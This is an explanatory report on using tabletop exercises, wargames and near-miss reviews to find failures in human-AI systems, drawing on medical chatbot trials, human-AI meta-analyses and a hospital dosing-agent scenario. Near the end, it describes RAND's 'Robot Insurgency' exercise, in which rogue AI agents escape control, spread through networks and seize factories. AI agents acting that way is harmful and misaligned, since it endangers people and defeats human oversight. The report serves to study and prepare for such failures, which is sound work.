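# Exercises, Wargames and Near-Miss Analysis for Finding Failures in Human-AI Systems

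## Background: static evaluations, exercises, wargames and incident reviews

Tabletop exercises, wargames, drills and incident reviews are ways to find out how an organisation fails. Armies, airlines and emergency services developed them to study staffs, fleets and flight crews. They apply to AI because a model seldom works alone. People ask it questions and act on the answers, and someone else may be responsible for catching mistakes.

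Suppose a hospital gives its ward doctors an AI model that advises on drug doses. Before buying it, the pharmacy tested the model on 500 written questions and marked 480 answers correct. One night a junior doctor asks about an antibiotic for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The answer opens with the standard dose and gives the lower dose for poor kidney function four lines further down. The doctor has a second patient waiting, so she reads the top line and prescribes the standard dose. The pharmacist who checks the charts doesn't come in until eight, and the patient gets too much. Anyone marking the model's reply against an answer sheet would have passed it because it included the right dose, and the doctor read it the way people in a hurry do.

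The 500 questions are a static evaluation, which is a test that gives a model fixed tasks and scores its outputs, with no person taking part. The failure that night occurred in a human-AI system, meaning one or more AI models together with the people, procedures and organisation that use or supervise them. This system included the model, the doctor, the layout of the answer and a pharmacy rota that had nobody on duty before eight. The failure was an interaction effect, since neither a test of the model nor an exam for the doctor would have revealed it.

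A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail, rather than a single instance of failure. Acting on the first line of an answer whose correction comes later is a failure mode, and the overdose is one occurrence of it. That occurrence proves that the mode exists, but it gives the hospital almost no idea whether to expect the next one in a week or in ten years. Only after someone has found the mode can the pharmacy write a static test for it, which would fail any answer that does not open with the dose for the patient in question.

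### Two axes

Methods for finding these failures differ in whether the events are invented or real, and in whether people describe their actions or perform them. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US government's doctrine for emergency exercises, already makes the second distinction by defining an exercise as an event "delivered through discussion or action". Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

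| | People describe their actions | People perform their actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented events** | Tabletop exercise, wargame | Drill and larger live exercises |
| **Real events** | Incident review, near-miss review | Live trial |

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles say how they would respond to a scenario. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a basic and an advanced form. In the basic form, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, and in the advanced form, organisers change the situation by sending in new messages, called injects. At the hospital, a facilitator would tell the night staff that the adviser has answered a question about a kidney patient, and ask what they would do next. The staff might well say that they would read the whole answer.

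In a drill, the same doctor uses the working screen, with a fictional patient and a ringing phone. A drill is a live exercise, meaning that people use or respond to a working system. It covers a single function, which observers measure against an established standard. Larger live exercises involve more departments and more activities, up to the full-scale exercise, in which crews and equipment go to the scene. HSEEP recommends a series of exercises of increasing complexity, so that people first talk through a plan and later test it by carrying it out.

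In a wargame, players make decisions against other players, and each decision changes the situation that follows. HSEEP classifies games as discussion-based exercises because nobody commits actual resources, but the category fits loosely, since a player cannot take back a move after hearing its adjudication (the ruling on its results). Definitions also differ on whether a wargame needs human players. NATO's covers any simulation of a military operation that follows set rules and data, which would include a computer running both sides. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) sets that definition aside because it leaves out the players' decisions. The British choice suits human-AI systems better, since the aim is to study what people decide when using a model.

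The ministry notes that organisers can also run wargames about semi-cooperative situations, such as agencies that have to work together. Hospital examples would include two wards competing for one on-call pharmacist, or someone playing a patient who has learned how to word a request so that the adviser approves an opioid.

Reviews describe real events after they happen. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, though organisations draw that line in different places. A near miss is, roughly, an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the nurse had queried the dose before giving the drug, the hospital would have had a near miss to review. Both kinds of review have the great advantage that the people involved acted without knowing anyone would study them, but the weakness that those people had to remember and explain their actions afterwards.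 The after-action report, the written record of what happened, why, and what should change, depends on those accounts and on machine logs.

A live trial avoids the problem of memory. One ward uses the adviser on real patients while observers record what the doctors ask, read and prescribe. The doctors' behaviour is about as close to ordinary work as a study can get, but the hospital exposes patients to the failure it is looking for.

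The two axes leave out whether the exercise uses the actual model, which matters a good deal for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence calls a simulation "live" when real people use real systems and "virtual" when real people use simulated ones. A doctor responding to answers that the organisers wrote in advance is using a simulated adviser, however realistic the ward. Such an exercise can expose a gap in the rota or a mistaken belief about who checks what, but it will expose the buried dose only if an organiser thought to include it.

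### Red-teaming and forecasting

In AI, red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to try to make it do what its developers want it never to do. Nobody attacked the hospital's adviser, and a red team looking for the worst answer it could extract might have spent weeks on the model without ever checking the order of the lines in a good answer. The term is broader in military use. The UK Ministry of Defence applies it to a range of structured critical techniques for improving a decision or a plan, and calls red teaming and wargaming "sister" techniques. A wargame can also involve red-teaming in the AI sense, as when one side tries to deceive the other side's AI model.

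Forecasting puts a probability on an event, which a wargame cannot do. According to the ministry, a wargame can illustrate that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and people can easily draw false lessons from a single run. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, who run games at the US Naval War College, write in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025) that looking for statistical forecasts in a wargame is a basic misunderstanding of the method.

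People still read games as forecasts, and a famous remark encourages this. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told the College in 1950 that its students had re-enacted the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. His remark leaves out the events that came up in the games but never happened, and there must have been many, because so many players tried so many variations. Nimitz was praising the breadth of what the students had imagined. A search for unknown failures needs that breadth, but it doesn't show how likely any imagined event was.

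### Training, testing a plan, and discovery

An exercise can train people, test a plan, or discover something that nobody involved knew. McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for officers at the Naval War College, wrote that every game ideally gives commanders both experience in making decisions and information for making them, but that in practice organisers do better to aim at one. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the same advice and calls the two kinds of game "learning" and "discovery". Its "discovery" category also includes games that check an existing plan, although these start from a list of what ought to happen and a search for the unknown does not.

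Two British cases from the ministry's handbook show the difference. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France, which tested, among other things, the arrangements for shipping the British Army across the Channel. The Admiralty had expected the crossing to take seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before the British could intervene.

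The Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which the Royal Navy ran from 1942 to 1945, began by trying to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. Players commanding the escorts viewed the board through a screen that hid the submarines' tracks and showed only what a captain would have seen. The games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships and using them as cover, not firing from outside the convoy as people had supposed. This is a good model of discovery because the games produced a hypothesis that outside evidence confirmed. The unit also used the same rules to train officers about to go on escort duty.

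Serving both purposes in a single session is harder. Controllers of the larger emergency exercises work from a master list of events, which HSEEP says keeps participants within predefined boundaries. That is sensible for testing a plan, but in a search for unknown failures, the participant who goes outside those boundaries may be the one worth following. McHugh describes game directors who sink a destroyer because it makes for a better game. The sinking may teach the players something, but nobody should cite it as a finding. A flawless performance is good news after a training drill, but after a search for failures it could mean either that the system is sound or that the exercise was too easy.

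Games also persuade their players, which can easily be mistaken for discovery. McHugh reprints Captain William McCarty Little's account of a game the College played in the summer of 1903. Most of the class had never doubted the custom of scattering the fleet among many stations, but after the game the class was unanimous that the fleet should stay concentrated. Little was delighted, because it had taken months to win over naval authorities who had not played by argument alone. The unanimity is evidence that the game persuaded the players, but it does not establish that concentration was the better policy. Little was also hardly a neutral witness, since he had introduced wargames to the College.

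Proposals for AI mix these purposes. In *Serious Games*, Mannes suggests wargames to work out how criminals might manipulate AI, and tabletop exercises to test an organisation's crisis plan. Mannes would also invite the communities that an AI system affects, so that they can watch its makers take decisions and the makers can learn what they think. Learning what the communities think is discovery, but letting them watch is meant to build trust, and organisers who want to win trust have a reason to prefer a session that goes smoothly. Similarly, a hospital that runs a drill to teach staff the adviser's menus trains them but learns very little about how the adviser fails.

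### Origins

According to McHugh, Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard Artillery devised the first wargame meant as a serious simulation of military operations. He did so in 1824 by adapting his father's 1811 game from modelled terrain to a map. Each move represented two minutes, dice helped decide the outcome of combat, and the map showed only troops that the enemy could have seen. General von Müffling, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, was cool at first when he watched a demonstration, but by the end he recommended the game to the whole army as training for war. King (2011), in *Artifact Spotlight*, traces wargaming at the US Naval War College to 1885, when Alfred T. Mahan and Little moved cardboard ships over drawing paper to study the tactics of past battles. The College's *About Wargaming* dates the practice from 1887, when Little lectured on it. Games entered the regular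 course in 1894, and the College now holds about 50 games and events a year.

Confidential reporting in aviation grew out of an accident that another crew had narrowly escaped. On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington through cloud, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *ASRS*, investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier, had realised it only after landing, and had told their company. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, announced a confidential, non-punitive reporting programme in May 1975. Because the FAA also disciplines pilots, it doubted that they would confide in it, so it asked NASA, which has no such powers, to run the programme.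 The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* dates their agreement to 15 August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating on 15 April 1976. About a year after its 25th anniversary, it had received more than 558,000 reports. NASA cautions that these are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, although people sometimes treat them as one.

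## Failures that arise between people and a model

In the hospital example, the overdose would probably not have happened if the adviser had put the kidney dose on the first line. Moving that line would not have changed the model's score or the doctor's knowledge of antibiotics. Let M be the share of cases that the model gets right alone, P the share that the person gets right alone, and S the share that they get right together. M and P do not determine S, so the hospital cannot calculate S by testing the model and the doctor separately. An interaction effect is a difference in S between two systems with the same M and P, and it can be a gain or a loss.

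### Why the model's score is not enough

Static evaluations arguably miss these effects because people choose what to tell a model and what to do with its answer, and both choices change as they gain experience with it. In a static evaluation, the writers supply every fact the model needs, and the marker treats the answer as the final result. The score therefore reflects how the model performs for a user who tells it everything and always follows its advice. Few users are like that, so a model with a single score can produce good results on one ward and poor results on another.

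Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has the facts, but users give it those facts only 60% of the time and follow good advice 70% of the time. Users would then succeed about 40% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would add less than two percentage points, while getting users to provide the facts 80% of the time would add about thirteen.

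Multiplying the figures assumes that they are independent, so that the cases people describe poorly are no harder for the model than the rest, and the people who describe them poorly are no more likely to ignore good advice. Out of 100 users, the model would fail 5 even with the facts, 40 would leave out something it needs, and 30 would ignore good advice. If no user had more than one of these problems, 75 would fail and 25 would succeed. If the problems overlapped as much as possible, 40 would fail and 60 would succeed. The three figures are therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 25% to 60%, and only a test of the whole system would narrow that range. The calculation also assumes that nobody succeeds without the model's help, which underestimates success because some people who ignore the advice will know what to do anyway.

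### A trial of medical chatbots

The most direct test of the argument is a randomised trial with members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots.) Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

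| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | significantly better than people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

The last row matters most for a health service, because people without a chatbot will usually search the web. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and also did better on the conditions the doctors had marked as serious.

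The transcripts show that the models often failed to suggest a relevant condition and that users often dropped the relevant ones they were given. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they read the full scenario. Even if every correct final answer came from the chat, users kept a relevant condition in only about half of the conversations that offered one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

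Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 users supplied more later. The model was sometimes at fault too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The results are limited partly because the participants were not ill or frightened, and people in pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions. The models date from 2024, so the 34.5% figure may not apply to current chatbots. A newer trial would help. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*,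 which compares a chatbot with ordinary internet search, is listed as completed in a trial registry.

The problem of missing facts may well outlast those models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper, cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 of 80 cases. Doctors get the history by asking for it, but a test scenario supplies it. The paper also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In borderline cases, mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect for a remark that doesn't change the symptoms.

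### The same exam with and without people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used ordinary exam questions, which may be easier to put into words than a diagnosis. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose results developers routinely publish. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b each answered every question 50 times. Online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with one of the models.

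When Chang, Anderson and Hofman made the models reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models reply freely cut the error to 10 points, so a better static evaluation does help. But across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with a user was only about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had come from the same distribution. The researchers also tried to predict the accuracy of people using the model from the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy alone, which is close to a direct test for an interaction effect. Their linear formula reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.63. A different formula might do better, but theirs left most of the variation between questions unexplained.

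Testing models with users instead of alone could change which one a buyer chooses. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, but by 9 points when users went straight to the model and by 5 when users tried the question themselves first.

Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern the static evaluation relies on, in which the user copies the question almost exactly, receives an answer and submits it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in just 36% of them. Usually the user had asked a related but different question, often leaving out something essential. Most of these failures therefore began with what people told the model. In the medical trial, people also failed to use much of the good advice they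 received.

Users also corrected some of the model's mistakes. Among workers who tried a question first, chatting with the model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right ones wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that the models raised people's accuracy by 16 to 24 points. It also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone, so an exam the doctor takes alone would be an imperfect guide to how well she works with the adviser. The two analyses disagree on whether a person with GPT-4o beats GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that the pair did better overall, while Chang, Anderson and Hofman, who let the model reply freely, found that the pair did worse on 57% of questions and better on 15%. Much of this disagreement is probably due to how the model was tested alone.

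There is less evidence that experience changes people's behaviour, because most experiments last less than an hour. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a longer randomised trial with novices in a biology laboratory. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using LLMs became less confident that LLMs were helpful, while participants without them became more confident. These ratings show that opinions changed, and it is reasonable to expect that use would change too, but they do not show whether it did.

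### Averages over many experiments

A single experiment may use an unusual task, so it is useful to check its result against a meta-analysis, which pools many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

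The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. On classifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

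A careful checker can make a good model's results worse. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A doctor overrules 20 of its 50 mistakes and 100 of its correct answers, and she is right in 70% of those 120 cases. The total is then 850 + 84 = 934 correct answers, 16 fewer than if she had accepted everything. A hospital might still want her to check the answers, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally and the 20 she overruled may have been the lethal ones.

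The experiments in that meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and its set of studies was almost entirely separate. It found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss as a quirk of early systems, because it appeared in both sets of studies.

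Results vary enormously between the experiments behind both averages, and a hospital can't use either average to predict what will happen on its own wards. The baseline is also slightly too high, because the better of two measured scores tends to be the luckier one. A loss is not inevitable, either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of the tests novices with LLMs scored close to or above the models alone.

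### Kinds of interaction failure

An average also doesn't show how a system fails. Seven failure modes come up repeatedly in human-AI systems, and each could occur with the hospital's adviser.

| Failure mode | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | A person accepts a wrong output that deserved a check | The adviser recommends penicillin, and the doctor prescribes it although the chart lists an allergy |
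| Under-reliance | A person rejects a correct output | After two false alarms, the doctor dismisses a correct warning that two drugs interact |
| Miscommunication | A needed fact does not get across, in either direction | The doctor does not mention that the patient weighs 40 kg, and the adviser gives the usual adult dose |
| Confusion about what the machine is doing | A person has a false belief about the model's current task or settings | A nurse thinks the adviser screens every prescription, but since an update it only answers questions |
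| Late handover | The model returns a task when the person has too little time or information to take over | Software adjusts an insulin drip all night and calls the doctor when the patient's blood sugar is already dangerously low |
| Fading vigilance | A person checks less after a long run of correct outputs | A pharmacist who has approved 900 correct doses barely looks at the next one |
| Unclear responsibility | Each party assumes that another is doing the check | The doctor leaves the check to the pharmacist, who believes that the software has done it |

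The penicillin case is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Over-reliance is a broader term that also covers cases where the person ignores no evidence. For example, a patient at home with no chart to consult can rely too much on a chatbot.

Riedl and Weidmann found a clear sign of over-reliance in a second dataset, in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or solved logic problems. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's advice with an explanation but could not ask the AI questions. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. The questions held enough information for some people to answer correctly, and the advice led others away from it.

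Measuring only over-reliance can mislead, because the easiest way to reduce it is to make people distrust all of the AI's advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students played clinicians classifying tissue samples. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. A hospital that tried such a warning would need to count how often its doctors then rejected correct advice as well as how often they accepted wrong advice.

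One event can involve several of these failures. The original overdose combined miscommunication with a gap in the rota. Either moving the line or hiring a night pharmacist would have prevented it, but the two changes would prevent different accidents in future. The experiments described so far mostly capture miscommunication and misplaced reliance, because they usually put one person in front of one model for a short session. Attention has little time to fade as it might over a long shift, and the person has no colleague to leave the check to.

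### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many developers ask a second model to play the user. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and AI agents work together, GPT-4.1 plays the human in the main experiments. If simulated users behaved like people, developers could replace static evaluations with simulated conversations and would not need volunteers. *MirrorBench* (2026) offers some support for this, citing work in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing.

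The medical trial gave a worse result when Bean and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people had. More damagingly, they did well at this in different scenarios from people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients, unlike people, chose the right level of care either every time or never.

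Two studies replaced the simulated customers with people in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests by looking up records and changing orders or bookings. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages, held back details and complained. They were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o playing a customer. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions based on these findings, some of its habits became more lifelike, but it resembled people less overall.

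Tests with simulated customers can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, and found that it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Five runs per task are few, so chance may explain part of this. The simulators were also less accurate for some people than for others, with an average error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

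Simulators are especially bad at predicting reliance. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with published data on 50 people who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. The closest model in their main comparison missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. The human sample was small, and they tested only open models of moderate size, so a stronger model might come closer.

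Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to about 0.64. For Llama, however, testing the model alone had already reached a correlation of 0.61. The training also required thousands of conversations with people, so it can get more use out of human data but cannot replace it.

Simulated users can help find possible failures. If a simulated patient gets a chatbot to recommend bed rest for a brain haemorrhage, the chatbot can give that advice, and someone should fix it. The test doesn't show whether, or how often, real patients would word the question that way. A test that finds no failures is even weaker evidence about real use, because the simulated users are so patient and forthcoming. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having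 people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, which seems sensible.

### More autonomous models

Another objection is that people will matter less as models do more of the work. An agent that reads the patient's record itself does not depend on a hurried doctor to mention the kidneys, and one that asks good questions can make up for a vague first message. The meta-analyses support part of this objection. When the AI is clearly better at a decision, letting a person overrule it tends to lower the average result.

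Users still affect agents that act autonomously. In the τ-bench comparison, changing only the customer moved the success rate by up to 14 percentage points. People also judged 33% of the interactions that passed the automatic check to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of those that failed it to be successes. The benchmark's known scoring faults may account for some of this disagreement, but an agent can also make exactly the change the test expects without giving the customer what they wanted.

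Greater autonomy also moves people from asking questions and reading answers to supervising, where late handover, fading vigilance and unclear responsibility can cause harm. For example, if an agent makes one serious mistake in every 200 prescriptions and a pharmacist approves 20 a day, she will see a mistake about once every ten working days, usually after a long run of correct prescriptions. If the agent were ten times more reliable, mistakes would be about 100 working days apart, and she would have even less practice at noticing them. Overdoses might well fall overall, which is a good reason to use the better agent, but its reliability score would not show whether she would catch the remaining mistakes.

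## Tabletop exercises

When a supervised agent seems to be going wrong, somebody has to decide whether to stop it. A hospital can rehearse that decision in an afternoon with a handful of staff in a meeting room. It doesn't need a working AI.

### Building an exercise

Organisers start with a question, which determines most of the exercise's design. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies and concluded, as McHugh had, that an exercise needs one primary aim, though most of the exercises it covered had several. "Are we ready for an AI failure?" is too broad to produce much except opinions. Organisers could instead ask "Who can suspend the agent at night, and on what evidence?", which should have a specific answer.

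It helps to take the question from a known weakness. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, drew lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly university students. Designers who relied on intuition tended to pick topics that interested them and miss their trainees' gaps. The paper suggests reading incident reports and talking to the people concerned before choosing a topic.

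Chambers and colleagues recommend that the scenario include local detail, a realistic time frame and some ambiguity early on. An exercise usually opens with a briefing that tells participants who they are, which tools they have and what powers they hold. Organisers who want to find gaps in authority should leave these powers out of the briefing and let the hospital's real rules apply. If the briefing says that the manager on call can suspend the agent, organisers won't find out whether the real manager believes they have that power.

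Participants should be the people who would face the problem, ideally playing themselves. Chambers and colleagues report that when a group lacks someone whose job matters to the scenario, the others can make wrong assumptions about what that person does. Rank also matters, because some people are afraid of making mistakes in front of certain colleagues. One remedy is to seat people of similar rank together and have the groups compare answers afterwards.

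The organisers then move the story forward with injects, such as emails, alerts or news reports. A few injects can cover weeks of events in an afternoon. Some require a decision, while others only supply a fact that becomes important later, so that the organisers can see whether anyone passes it on.

The facilitator delivers the injects, keeps time and presses for decisions. Narrow questions work better than general ones. Chambers and colleagues give the example of asking whether to close schools at this point. The facilitator also has to draw out disagreement and slow down a group that agrees too soon. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that divided facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an exercise meant to find failures, the worst error of commission is probably helping a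 stuck group, for example by telling them that "the manager can authorise that", because this hides the gap that the exercise should expose.

The exercise ends with a discussion, often called a hot wash, while memories are fresh. Some organisers hold a second one a few weeks later, when participants have had time to think. The after-action report records what participants decided after each inject, what they did not know, and who will fix those gaps. It should separate what participants said from what notetakers inferred, because readers will otherwise take both as findings.

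### Three injects on a night shift

Suppose the hospital has replaced its adviser with an agent that reads blood results and changes drug doses overnight on six wards. The organisers invite a ward doctor, a senior nurse, the on-call pharmacist, an IT officer, the manager on call and an engineer from the agent's supplier. Before the scenario begins, the facilitator asks each of them to write down privately who watches the agent at night, and collects the answers.

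| Time in the scenario | Inject | Question to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | A nurse reports that the agent has halved the antibiotic dose of two patients whose charts show healthy kidneys | Do you suspend the agent now, and who gives the order? |
| 23:15 | IT finds that the agent has changed 64 prescriptions since 18:00, and its log lists the new doses but not the blood results behind them | What would you need to know to decide, and who can tell you before the midnight doses? |
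| 00:05 | The supplier reports that its software flagged the agent's behaviour at 19:00 and emailed the pharmacy | Who should have acted on the warning? |

At 22:40 the doctor wants the agent switched off. The pharmacist can cancel a prescription but has no control over the software. The IT officer can switch the agent off, but she believes she needs the medical director's approval, while the manager thinks the doctor's approval is enough. The failure occurs because the hospital bought the agent without deciding who had the authority to stop it outside office hours, not because anyone at the table is slow or careless.

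The 23:15 inject shows that the group is missing two facts. The agent may have read a newer blood test than the one on the chart, in which case the lower doses are correct, but the log doesn't show whether it did. Nobody knows whether suspending the agent would restore the old doses or leave the new ones in place, and even the engineer has to look it up. The group therefore can't compare the danger of leaving the agent on with the danger of turning it off, even if its authority to decide is clear.

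After the last inject, the facilitator reads out the slips. The participants had made conflicting assumptions about who watches the agent. The nurse had written that the pharmacist does, the pharmacist had named the supplier, and the engineer had named the pharmacy, whose inbox nobody opens before eight. The exercise uses written slips because, once people have heard about the unread email, several will remember having had doubts all along.

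If a group suspends the agent at 22:41, the organisers have a problem, because the next inject depends on the agent still running. Vykopal and colleagues found in their 2024 review that published exercises mostly follow a fixed sequence. They later reported that designers found it hardest to plan for participants not taking the expected action. It would be better to have a second version ready than to announce that the off switch has failed. In that version, the agent is off and one tired doctor has to go through forty blood results by hand. A scenario that leaves out the drawbacks of suspending an agent makes the decision too easy.

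Organisers should also include some runs in which the agent is right. If the agent malfunctions in every scenario, hospital staff will learn to rely on it too little and suspend it at the first complaint.

### RAND's rogue agents

RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. By one common definition, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. The team held 52 exercises using nine scenarios in about a year, according to Girven, one of its members.

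*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The runs began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, in groups of 11 to 14, included 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had only one official. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

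In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, investigators establish that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

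Participants wanted above all to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue agent was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they questioned whether the United States could do so on a large scale, and nobody had a list of which systems to unplug first.

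In the second turn, all four groups recommended plans that depended on coordinating with companies and foreign governments, but participants in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to do it. This is a better example of discovery than the finding that attribution mattered, which was predictable because participants were asked how to respond without being told who the attacker was.

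This is a good argument for repeating an exercise with different people. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing a problem, a single run will miss it 75% of the time, and four runs will all miss it about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Four groups are far too few to estimate the true chance, but the result shows that a competent group can overlook something basic. Finding no problems in a single tabletop is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

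Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the proposed responses between runs, so differences between groups may partly reflect those changes. The notetakers also recorded capabilities that participants only implied would be useful, so some items on the final wish list are the analysts' inferences. Because the team chose to emphasise loss of control over AI, the groups' alarm doesn't indicate how likely such an attack is.

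Nearly all the findings concern government coordination. No participant supervised an AI model or relied on its advice, and the agents in the story never replied to anyone. The exercise came closest to human-AI interaction when the groups discussed how to stop the machines. They did not know who could order a selective shutdown or what it would do, the same two gaps the hospital staff faced at 22:40 and 23:15. Participants also had to guess at the agents' goals. They reasonably concluded that they would need to understand a rogue AI's motives better, but an exercise with silent agents could not help them do so.

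### Three European cabinets

A later set of exercises dealt with people misusing AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

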